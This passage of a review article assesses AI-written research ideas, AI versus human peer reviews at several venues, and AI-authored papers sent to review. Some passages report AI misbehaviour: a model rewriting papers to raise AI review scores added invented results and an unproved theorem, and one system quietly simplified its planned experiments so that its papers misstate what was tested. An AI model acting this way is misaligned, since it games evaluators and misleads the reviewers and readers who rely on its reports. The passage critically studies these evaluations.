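| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | −10.9 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | −11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | −20.3 |

The AI proposals scored closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five probability ranges. Their average rating was near the 50–70% range for the human papers and in the 30–50% range for the AI proposals.

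The contrast between quality scores and expected success was clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its proposals scored higher than the human papers on presentation (75.0), contribution (63.5) and, narrowly, soundness (51.0), but reviewers expected them to succeed less often, with a rating of 61.7. Each model contributed only 16 proposals, so small differences between models mean little.

These ratings fit the execution study, in which AI ideas scored well as proposals but worse once researchers carried them out. However, nobody carried out the AI proposals here, so the reviewers were again predicting. They were also comparing plans with finished work. Each reviewer saw a title, an abstract and a structured summary that left out results, but the abstract of a published paper usually reports them. A reviewer who has read that a method worked will naturally give it a high chance of success, which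 probably explains some of the 20-point gap.

The human papers were also a harder standard than the human ideas in the execution study, because researchers could fix or abandon whatever did not work before publishing. This may be why the AI proposals scored lower on every measure here, although the 2024 reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel and at least as promising. This difference in results is not evidence that newer models have worse ideas.

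Zhong and colleagues also wanted to know whether proposals without a matching human paper were opportunities that researchers had overlooked. Reviewers gave these proposals 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for those with a match. The team concludes that the unmatched ideas were weaker, but the evidence is only suggestive because each group had only 48 proposals and their overall ratings were almost the same (37.9 and 39.2).

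#### Who seemed to have written them

Reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers to be AI-generated. If "unclear" is counted as not answering "AI", d′ is about 1.4, similar to that of the physicists who judged one-page plans. Those physicists rated AI and human plans equally, whereas these reviewers rated the AI work lower. Suspicion of AI may have lowered the proposals' scores somewhat, but the small gap in presentation scores makes a large penalty across all criteria less likely.

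The false-alarm rate of 39% is high for papers by working researchers. One likely reason is that every document, including the human papers, came with a structured summary written by a language model. Some of the researchers may also have used AI to write their abstracts.

### Ideas that sound novel

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) also scored AI-written ideas by comparing them with later papers, and took into account how successful those papers became. Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. It received papers found by a search for half of them and only the name of the topic for the other half. A program then looked for similar work among 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025.

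Each idea received the score of its highest-scoring matching paper. A paper's score depended on its citations and on whether it had appeared at a leading conference. An idea with no sufficiently similar paper scored zero. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, separately rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality.

Qwen rated the ideas written without a literature search as more novel than those written with one (7.11 out of 10 compared with 6.68). But only 42% of the ideas written without a search resembled a later paper, compared with 81% of those written with one. Among the ideas written with a search, those that Qwen rated as more novel tended to have lower scores based on later papers (a correlation of −0.29). Among the ideas written without a search, the correlation was weaker (−0.14) and not statistically significant.

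Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never become real research. One idea, for a game-theoretic approach to making several AI systems behave as intended, scored 8.0 out of 10 for overall quality but matched no later paper. Jiang considers it too broad to be publishable.

At least part of the correlation has a simpler explanation. An unusual idea resembles fewer papers from any period, so more novel ideas would tend to be less similar to later work even if Qwen judged novelty perfectly. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue ideas that open entirely new directions.

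Llama may also have been trained on some of the papers it seemed to predict, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period its ideas were supposed to anticipate. Jiang nevertheless treats the six months as a safety margin.

No people judged these ideas, and there were no human ideas for comparison, so the negative correlation describes only how one language model judges novelty. The one-point fall in novelty scores among the AI ideas that researchers carried out is more direct evidence that scientists make the same mistake.

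## Peer reviews written by machines and by scientists

A peer review is easier to check than a research idea, because it concerns a paper that already exists. If a reviewer complains that the authors ignored a known bias in their data, anyone can check the paper. Reviewing is also a better test of judgment than writing an abstract, because a reviewer has to find problems the authors did not mention and decide which matter, while a model writing an abstract only has to restate what the paper says.

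Not every experiment on AI reviews asks for this kind of checking. In several, people only gave their impression of a whole review.

### Ratings of whole reviews

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major artificial intelligence conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. A language model checked each paper in five stages for problems with its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

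Authors and committee members could then fill in a survey about any review they had seen, human or AI. They rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. The AI reviews had better average ratings on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for spotting technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). The human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (a difference of 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

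The conference had labelled the AI-written reviews, so enthusiasm for AI or suspicion of it could have affected every rating. The survey was also voluntary, and its 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of those reviews.

A less obvious problem is that the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of the responses about human ones. Authors have reason to be hard on human reviewers, who may have just recommended rejecting their paper, and less reason to resent an AI review, which made no recommendation. The mix cannot explain the whole result, since Biswas and colleagues found larger differences among authors than among committee members. But resentment could have widened the gap among authors.

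Committee members disagreed about how far the AI reviews could replace human ones. While 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Authors in another survey preferred the human reviews. Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, contacted 408 authors whose manuscripts had gone through Review Commons, a service that organises peer review of biology preprints. They gave participants an AI review of the same manuscript, produced by a tool called qed, and 109 authors rated both. The human reviews scored higher on qualities such as insight and use of evidence, and the two were about level on clarity and politeness.

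These authors also knew the source of each review. Two of the article's three authors had founded the company behind qed, but the result went against their own product, which makes it more believable. Each AI review was compared with the combined comments of about three people, a higher standard than at AAAI-26. When asked how they would like to use such tools, the surveyed authors most often chose checking their own manuscripts before submission. They showed very little interest in journals that rely mainly on AI reviews.

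### A blinded test at a cardiology journal

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to hide whether each review came from a person or an AI. They took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted 20 after revision and rejected 20, along with the 77 human reviews from the first round. They used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to produce 41 new reviews, one for each manuscript and a second for one of them.

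Two investigators who knew where each review came from rewrote all 118 reviews in a common template. They removed bullet points, numbered lists, formulaic openings and other typical signs of AI writing. Two experienced editors, who did not know the source, then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities.

The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews had their largest leads on balance (1.88 against 1.42) and on precision, meaning how specific and accurate the criticism was (1.90 against 1.44). The two groups differed significantly on every quality except politeness.

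Zancanaro and colleagues did not ask the editors to guess who had written each review, so we don't know whether the editors could tell the AI reviews from the human ones. The team acknowledges that some signs of AI writing may have remained after the reviews were reworded. The rewording could also have changed the scores, since the people who decided how to rephrase each review knew its source. The team does not say whether the editors checked the criticisms against the manuscripts, which they would have needed to do to judge whether a comment was correct and not just specific.

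For the main comparison, the team checked reviewers' recommendations against the journal's final decisions, not the editors' scores. It counted any recommendation short of rejection as a vote for publication. The AI reviews matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), leaving out eight manuscripts on which the human vote was tied. When each review was counted separately, 68.3% of AI reviews and 67.5% of human reviews matched the decision.

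Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human ones in this respect, but they report no test that could support this. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference between 67.5% and 71.9% runs from about 26 percentage points in favour of the human reviewers to about 17 in favour of the AI. The AI could therefore be wrong an extra quarter of the time, which few editors would accept in a reviewer.

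The comparison may also have been unfair in both directions. The journal's editors had the human reviews when they made their decisions, but not the AI ones, which should have favored the human reviewers. The models, however, worked in "deep research" mode, which searches the web, and all 40 manuscripts have since appeared in print. A model that found the published version could have learned which journal had accepted it. The article does not mention any measure to prevent this.

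### 2,960 criticisms rated one at a time

A score for a whole review does not show whether its individual criticisms are right. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to look more closely. They measured how much GPT-4's comments overlapped with those of human reviewers at Nature-family journals and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked more than 300 researchers to rate GPT-4's feedback on their own manuscripts. But GPT-4 itself judged which comments matched, and the researchers rated the feedback as a whole.

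Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists rate every criticism in human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, and all had public original manuscripts and human reviews. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 items, each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subfields, about half of them faculty members, spent 469 hours rating the items.

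GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote one review of every paper. The models had access to the manuscript, its figures and supplementary files, and any submitted computer code. They could run programs and search the web, but the team blocked the publishers' sites so that the models could not look up the published paper or its reviews. But some of the papers date from as early as 2020, so the models may have seen them in training.

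#### One human item and one AI item

Two comments on the same chemistry paper show how different machine and human reviews look. The paper presents a faster way to simulate how molecules move. A human reviewer asked in two sentences for one of its figures to include a comparison with an established simulation method, or for the text to at least mention that method.

An AI reviewer criticised a calculation central to the new technique, which learns from a growing set of molecular shapes. The calculation can break down when two shapes are nearly identical. The reviewer quoted the sentence in the paper that describes the calculation, the line of code that performs it without any safeguard, and a warning from the manual of the software library the code uses. It added a paragraph of comment to each quotation, and also reported that a small test of the code had produced an error.

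The human item calls on knowledge of what other chemists use. The AI item took patience with code that few human reviewers would open.

#### From correct to fully positive

The scientists rated each item in up to three steps:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated? If not, the rating ends there.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? Typing errors and matters of style count as marginal. The rating ends if the item is not significant.
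3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning for it?

An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, fully significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewers at each step. It counts an item twice if two scientists rated it.

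| | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items rated | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 (94% of all items) | 384 (87% of all items) |
| Correct and fully significant | 570 (53% of correct items) | 260 (68% of correct items) |
| Fully positive | 544 (48% of all items) | 259 (59% of all items) |

With every paper weighted equally, the fully positive share was 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.2% for the top-rated human (p = .009). The 95% interval for the difference was 3 to 20 percentage points. Claude's share was 53.1% and Gemini's was 50.2%, neither significantly different from the top-rated human's. The lowest-rated human's share was 36.2%.

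GPT-5.2's lead comes almost entirely from the second step, significance, which is also the judgment on which the scientists agreed least. For 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same items independently. They gave the same answer on significance 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness and 88% for evidence. The figures for correctness and evidence overstate how well the scientists agreed, because two raters who approve of nearly everything will usually agree by chance. A preference that most raters shared could explain part of the lead, as with the novelty ratings of research ideas.

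### What the average hides

GPT-5.2 scored higher on the composite measure despite making mistakes more often. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human, but no more often than the lowest-rated one.

| Average across papers | Correct | Significance of correct items (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
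| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

Authors have to spend time showing that an incorrect criticism is wrong, and an editor outside the subfield may believe it. The composite does not reflect this harm, because it scores a false accusation the same as a note about a typo, since neither is fully positive.

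#### Sixteen weaknesses

The scientists could also comment in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of the scientists' complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was that the AI reviewers did not know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out material that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the material was missing, but explained that it stays inside CERN, where the experiment took place, and that nobody expects authors to release it.

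Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper. In 37, the AI reviewer had said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude, for example, criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, but the study describes such a correction over eight lines, with an equation. Kim and colleagues blame the way the AI reviewers handle long material, because a model that has read more than it can hold continues from a summary and loses details.

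Kim and colleagues' claim that human reviewers do not share these 16 weaknesses goes beyond their evidence, because they did not sort complaints about human reviews in the same way. Human reviewers also overlook passages and make excessive demands, and the lowest-rated ones made incorrect criticisms about as often as the models did.

The scientists also praised the AI reviews, most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). One was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to rarely doing so because it takes time.

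#### Models that repeat each other

A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed. Kim and colleagues compared each item in a review with every item in the other reviews of the same paper, and counted two items as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. They first tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs that people had sorted, and it classified 93% of them correctly. They then used it to compare the 65,704 pairs and adjusted the results for its errors.

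About 21% of the pairs of items from two different models were similar, compared with 3% of the pairs from two different people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, which averaged 4.2 items for the AI and 8.8 for the humans. Two reviews with four items each produce 16 pairs, and two with nine items each produce 81. If half the points in each review also appeared in the other, about 13% of the pairs would match for the short reviews but only about 6% for the long ones. Length therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two. After allowing for it, the models were still about three times as likely as people to repeat each other's points.

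Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same tendency with a different method. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and used software to measure how similar the reviews were in meaning and wording. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. When the team compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review, the gap was wider, at 0.84 for AI reviews and 0.66 for human reviews.

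Some of this similarity came from stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase of that length appeared in more than 1% of a sample of human reviews. The AI reviews were about three times as long as the human ones, which gives phrases more chances to recur. Both models also worked from the same prompt, and different prompts might produce more varied reviews.

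In the Nature-family experiment, one AI review covered 27% of the points in a human review, about the same as a second human review (26%). All three AI reviews together covered 46%. An editor who replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would therefore lose about half of the human reviewers' criticisms.

#### Points that no human raised

About 26% of the AI items matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 82% of these unmatched items correct, almost the same as for AI items that matched a human point (84%). They rated a smaller share of the unmatched items correct, important and well supported (48% against 55%), mainly because fewer were rated highly significant.

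This is the experiment's best evidence that the models do more than imitate ordinary reviews. A model that had learned only how reviews usually sound could produce plausible complaints that no human had made, but about half of them would be unlikely to survive a specialist's scrutiny. The exact share is uncertain (95% interval 16% to 35%) because it depends on GPT-5.4's matching.

### How fair was the comparison?

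Kim and colleagues told the models to list at most five criticisms, include only major problems and check each one before submitting it. The human reviewers had no such limit, and one review listed 72 items. They wrote for authors and editors who also want to hear about unclear sentences and missing references.

The limit seems more likely to have helped the AI on a measure based on shares, though Kim and colleagues see it as a stricter standard for the AI. A human reviewer who makes five excellent criticisms and lists five typing errors scores 50%, while a model that makes only three excellent criticisms scores 100%. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to items by top-rated humans and 259 to items by GPT-5.2, so the best human reviewer of a paper typically supplied about twice as many criticisms of the highest quality as GPT-5.2. The lowest-rated humans received 244, about the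 same as GPT-5.2.

Neither measure is clearly the right one. Authors may prefer three strong criticisms to ten of mixed quality, and the five-item limit stopped the models from adding more. Kim and colleagues later allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15 items, though they didn't use human raters for this test. The model wrote 7.4 items on average instead of 3.6, and the fully positive share stayed at about 95%. The instruction to report only major problems may therefore have mattered more than the five-item limit.

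That later test used an AI judge, which was probably too generous. On nearly the same papers, it rated 89% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, while the scientists had passed 60%. AI reviewers were similarly generous to AI-written plans in the physics experiment.

The scientists' overall impressions favoured the models less than their item ratings did. After rating all the items, each scientist marked which AI reviews were at least as good as the best human review of that paper. GPT-5.2 met that standard in 48.6% of cases, Claude in 32.1% and Gemini in 30.3%. Against the worst human review, the figures were 73.4%, 68.8% and 59.6%. The best of about three reviewers for a Nature-family journal is a demanding standard, and a model that meets it about half the time is a capable reviewer. But the scientists preferred the best human review to GPT-5.2's in just over half of cases, even though GPT-5.2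 had the higher share of fully positive items.

#### Raters who knew the source

The raters knew which reviews came from models. Their rating sheets called them "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3". Even without these labels, the raters would have recognized them by their format, because every AI item had a headed claim followed by quotations and comments.

This knowledge could have biased the ratings in either direction. Some scientists may have looked harder for mistakes in the AI reviews, just as the board members in the *Stroke* contest were reluctant to choose essays they thought an AI had written. Others may have given a model extra credit for reading code at all. The format probably helped the models' evidence ratings, because they were instructed to quote their evidence. But that would not explain much of GPT-5.2's lead, because 95% of the top-rated humans' significant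 items also had enough evidence.

The ratings still deserve more trust than the AAAI-26 survey. A scientist who dislikes AI can call a whole review unhelpful without giving a reason, but would find it harder to call a criticism incorrect when the page it refers to shows that it is right.

#### Papers that had all succeeded

Every paper in the experiment was later published in a Nature-family journal. The models and the human reviewers read the pre-review versions, so there were real faults to find, but presumably few that the authors could not fix or the journal could not accept. The sample could therefore hardly test one of a reviewer's main duties, which is to recognise a paper that nobody should publish.

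The models might have done better on weak papers, because the errors in them may be more obvious. They might also have done worse, if a model that finds four or five major problems in a good paper finds as many in a bad one, since an editor could not then use its reviews to tell the two apart. In the cardiology experiment, which included rejected papers, the AI reviews recommended rejecting 12 of the 20 manuscripts the journal had rejected and 5 of the 20 it had accepted.

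### Scores and decisions at ICLR 2026

Conference reviewers give each paper a score as well as comments, and committees rely on these scores when they choose papers. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3.

The models' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.15). The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was similar, at 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. The two models' scores correlated much more closely with each other (0.49).

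AI scores were also easy to raise. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite that would score higher. The model could not run new experiments, but AI reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Most of the changes were stylistic, but when the team read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, one now reported invented results and another contained a new theorem without a proof. The team did not show the rewritten papers to human reviewers, who might also have given them higher scores.

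The largest comparison used reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Detection software had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues took the 8,015 papers with at least one such review and at least one other, and checked how well the human and AI scores each predicted the committee's decision. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Guessing would identify the accepted paper 50% of the time.

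Baumann and colleagues regard this as a measurable drawback of relying on AI reviews. But the committee saw the human scores before deciding, so those scores influenced the decisions they seem to predict. It also saw the AI scores, which reviewers had submitted as their own, but these usually counted for less. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and on most of these papers probably only one was AI-generated. If the committee had simply averaged all the scores, the human scores would have predicted the result better even if they were no better as judgments of the papers, because they made up most of the average.

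A more even comparison uses the smaller set of 1,850 papers that had at least two reviews of each kind. In that set, the human scores were right about 80% of the time and the AI scores about 75%. The remaining gap could mean that human reviewers judged the papers better, or that the committee trusted their reviews more. Committee members may well have discounted reviews that seemed AI-written.

The AI scores may not have come from an AI. The software examined only the text, so a reviewer could have chosen the score and had a model write the justification. The "human" group also included reviews that people had written with some help from AI.

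A committee's decision is a rough measure of a paper's quality. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

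## Complete machine-written papers sent to peer review

Acceptance by a conference is evidence of a paper's quality only if the reviewers would have rejected a worse one. In 2005, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with random computer-science jargon and adds meaningless graphs and references. A conference in Florida accepted one of its papers without getting any reviews. Venues that said they reviewed their submissions also accepted SCIgen papers, and in 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 of them from conference proceedings. Any computer scientist who read a page would have seen that it was nonsense, so these acceptances are more evidence of poor screening by the venues than of the program's ability.

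### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

Papers by current systems at least make sense. The best-documented case is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. In early 2025 the team sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the experiment. The team's earlier technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about how they chose the papers.

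The system produced each paper in three steps:

1. It received the theme of the workshop, which was about deep-learning methods that had failed to work as hoped. It proposed ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and searched Semantic Scholar so that it could drop ideas too close to existing papers.
2. It wrote and ran its own code. It began with a basic version, tuned the settings, ran the main experiments and then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. At each stage it tried several versions of the code in parallel, attempted to repair those that crashed and carried the best one forward. A model that can read images checked the graphs for faults such as missing legends.
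3. It combined the results into figures, wrote the whole paper and revised it to fit the workshop's four-page limit.

#### What people selected

Nobody edited the code, results or text, but people chose at several stages which work went forward. The system first proposed about 20 ideas. The team then changed the system's instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and it proposed about 20 more. The team picked three of these 40 or so ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best finished paper for each. Lu and colleagues say they also checked whether the code correctly carried out the idea, which workshop reviewers would not normally do.

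Yamada and colleagues compare this filtering to a professor deciding which of many students' papers are ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor who does this contributes some of the research judgment. Lu and colleagues argue that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but reviewers would presumably have rejected a larger share of the unfiltered papers. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and left for later the question of how often it could do so.

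Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, estimates in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. If that is the cost of one run, an accepted paper costs more, because someone also has to pay for the discarded runs and for the experts who choose which runs to keep.

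#### Scores of 6, 7 and 6

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including the three by The AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. Nobody asked them to guess who wrote each paper, so the experiment has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Lu and colleagues still call it a version of an "AI scientist Turing test", and Sakana AI has promoted it as the "Turing Test" of science. The experiment's main strength is that the reviewers were doing their ordinary job and making real decisions about most of the papers.

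One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the usual threshold for acceptance. The other two papers scored below that threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference, so an author submitting three typical papers would get at least one accepted about 97% of the time. Only one of the system's three papers was accepted, which is below the workshop's average, but three typical papers would do no better about 22% of the time. With so few papers, the system's true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who did not take part in the project, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

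The paper also did not complete the review process, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded. The organisers therefore never held the final review, in which they could have overruled the scores. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says the organisers might have rejected the paper. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

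Newer models may well do better. In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the model that writes the code. Anthropic released it in May 2025, after the workshop's reviews, so older models must have produced the three submissions. Lu and colleagues report that papers improve with newer models, but they measured this with their own AI reviewer. On papers from 2025, the AI reviewer matched ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers achieved in an experiment at another conference. However, it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the comparable figure for the human reviewers was 17%.

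### Faults in the successful paper

The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer sums. The method penalises the network when its internal representation changes abruptly from one symbol to the next. It did not help and sometimes made training worse.

Yamada and colleagues examined the paper and its code and found several faults, some of which could not be detected from the paper alone.

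| Fault | What a reviewer needed to find it |
|---|---|
| A caption misinterpreted a graph of the network's errors | The paper |
| The text contradicted a graph in which one type of network clearly beat another | The paper |
| The paper credited a well-known network design from 1997 to a 2016 textbook | The paper and some knowledge of the field |
| The description of the penalty was unclear and could mislead readers about where it applied | The code |
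| The training and test data overlapped by about 57% | The code or the data |
| One network's perfect score mainly reflected an easy task | Further experiments |

The overlap is probably the most serious fault. The paper was about how networks handle new combinations, and a test that repeats many of the training examples measures this poorly.

The unclear description seems to have led at least one reviewer to approve of an experiment that the system had not run. The system had applied its penalty to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. Yamada and colleagues worried that readers would think it applied to the hidden states, which store information about the input the network has processed so far. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it that way.

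The team also published a second review, which gave the paper a 6. This reviewer reported a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Neither published review mentions the caption, the contradictory graph or the wrong citation, although all three were visible in the paper.

The topic of the workshop may also have helped. Papers about methods that fail are usually hard to publish, but the organizers of this workshop wanted them. Sakana AI defends its choice of workshop by saying that science needs a place for negative results, which is reasonable. But a negative result is particularly hard to judge without the code, because a programming mistake can make a good method look useless.

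Yamada and colleagues considered the paper technically sound and borderline for the workshop, and they thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They deserve credit for publishing so many of the paper's faults, because outsiders would otherwise know little more than the scores.

### Company claims for Carl and Zochi

Autoscience Institute, a start-up, says that workshops at the same conference accepted three of the four papers it submitted from its AI system, Carl. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know Carl was an AI system and that the amount of human help varied between papers.

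Autoscience contrasts its three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three. According to Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, it also points out that Carl's papers went through the final review and were sent to standard workshops instead of one devoted to negative results. The difference in acceptance rates is very weak evidence that Carl is better, because a gap at least this large would arise by luck about half the time even if both systems were equally good.

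The venues also differed in how demanding they were. TechForge (2025) reports that Carl's papers were in the Tiny Papers track. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI says that this track has lower requirements than most ICLR workshops, and that a rival group, evidently Autoscience, had submitted partly AI-generated papers to it. According to Sakana AI, the reviewers on average recommended rejecting these papers, but the track's organisers accepted them. It adds that people had written the related work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and layout.

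Sakana AI had an obvious interest in making Carl's success look small, which makes its footnote the best available confirmation that the acceptances were real. Sakana refers there to published reviews of two of the papers and does not dispute the decisions. The claim about human help is harder to apply to Carl's later work. Buntz reports that an ICLR workshop also accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl, and that Autoscience says people made only minor changes to its citations and formatting. He does not mention any independent check of Autoscience's claim.

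Another company, Intology, says a paper by its system Zochi passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Leading machine-learning conferences accept about 20–30% of submissions to their main programmes, so if ACL is similar, its review would be much harder to pass than a workshop's. *Scientific American* reports this as the company's claim and does not say whether it verified it.

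According to the same article, people verified Zochi's results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. The verification matters because ordinary reviewers mostly cannot check results themselves. Answering reviewers' questions is the part of peer review that most resembles Turing's interrogation, because it can reveal whether an author understands the work. If people handled the correspondence, the acceptance does not show that Zochi could have.

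### Five AI papers among fifteen human ones

Nobody selected a set of human papers to match these accepted ones and had the same people rate both. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. They built a system that proposes ideas for medical AI, runs the experiments and writes the papers, and then had ten experts rate its work alongside human papers.

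All 20 papers in the test were about judging the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The Medical AI Scientist wrote five of them. The other 15 came from three conferences on medical imaging and bioinformatics, five each from MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM. Wu and colleagues found these 15 by keyword search, giving priority to highly cited papers, and removed their fonts and layouts so that the experts could not recognise a conference's template.

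Each expert had more than five years' experience as a first author in the field. They did not know the source of the papers and scored them from 1 to 5 on novelty, coherence, coverage (how thorough the experiments were), clarity and reproducibility.

Wu and colleagues describe the AI papers' scores as broadly in line with those of the human papers on all five qualities. They show most of the ratings in a chart and give numbers in the text only for coverage, on which the AI papers averaged 3.44 and the human papers 3.68. They report no equivalence test to support the claim that the papers were comparable. Five AI papers are also too few to establish much about the system's typical work, however many experts read them.

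The introduction reports an average score of 4.60 for the AI papers, given by an AI reviewer that scores papers from 0 to 10. Readers can easily mistake this score for the experts' verdict because it comes directly after the description of the ten experts, and on a scale from 1 to 5 it would be almost perfect. The AI reviewer gave the MICCAI papers 4.86, the BIBM papers 4.06 and the ISBI papers 3.74.

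#### A familiar task and an interested team

Diabetic retinopathy is a favourable choice for an automated system because years of research have produced public collections of labelled images, methods to build on and accepted measures of success. In one of its modes, the Medical AI Scientist starts with a description of the task, a dataset, reference papers and the results of existing methods. A good paper produced under these conditions shows that the system can vary and combine known techniques, but not that it could have identified a worthwhile medical question.

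The blinding may also have been weaker than it looks, because experts who had published in this field for five years had a good chance of recognising highly cited papers on a popular task. Wu and colleagues do not report asking the experts which papers they recognised or which they thought an AI had written. Highly cited papers also tend to be older, which could have affected the scores because an older method may seem less novel to someone reading it now.

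The people who built the system also ran the test. They chose the task and the human papers, and they do not say how they chose the five AI papers. They may have favoured the system without meaning to. As further evidence for the system, they report that a conference on AI scientists accepted one of its papers. The conference accepted 36.8% of its 114 submissions, a lower rate than the ICLR workshop's, but its subject may attract reviewers sympathetic to machine-written research.

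Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system's methods do not match the best existing ones and can be too complicated. They add that when a design is too demanding, the system may simplify or weaken parts of it while writing the code, so the experiment no longer matches the plan. Readers who see only the paper might rate the design highly without knowing that the system tested a simpler one.

### Theories written to fit the results

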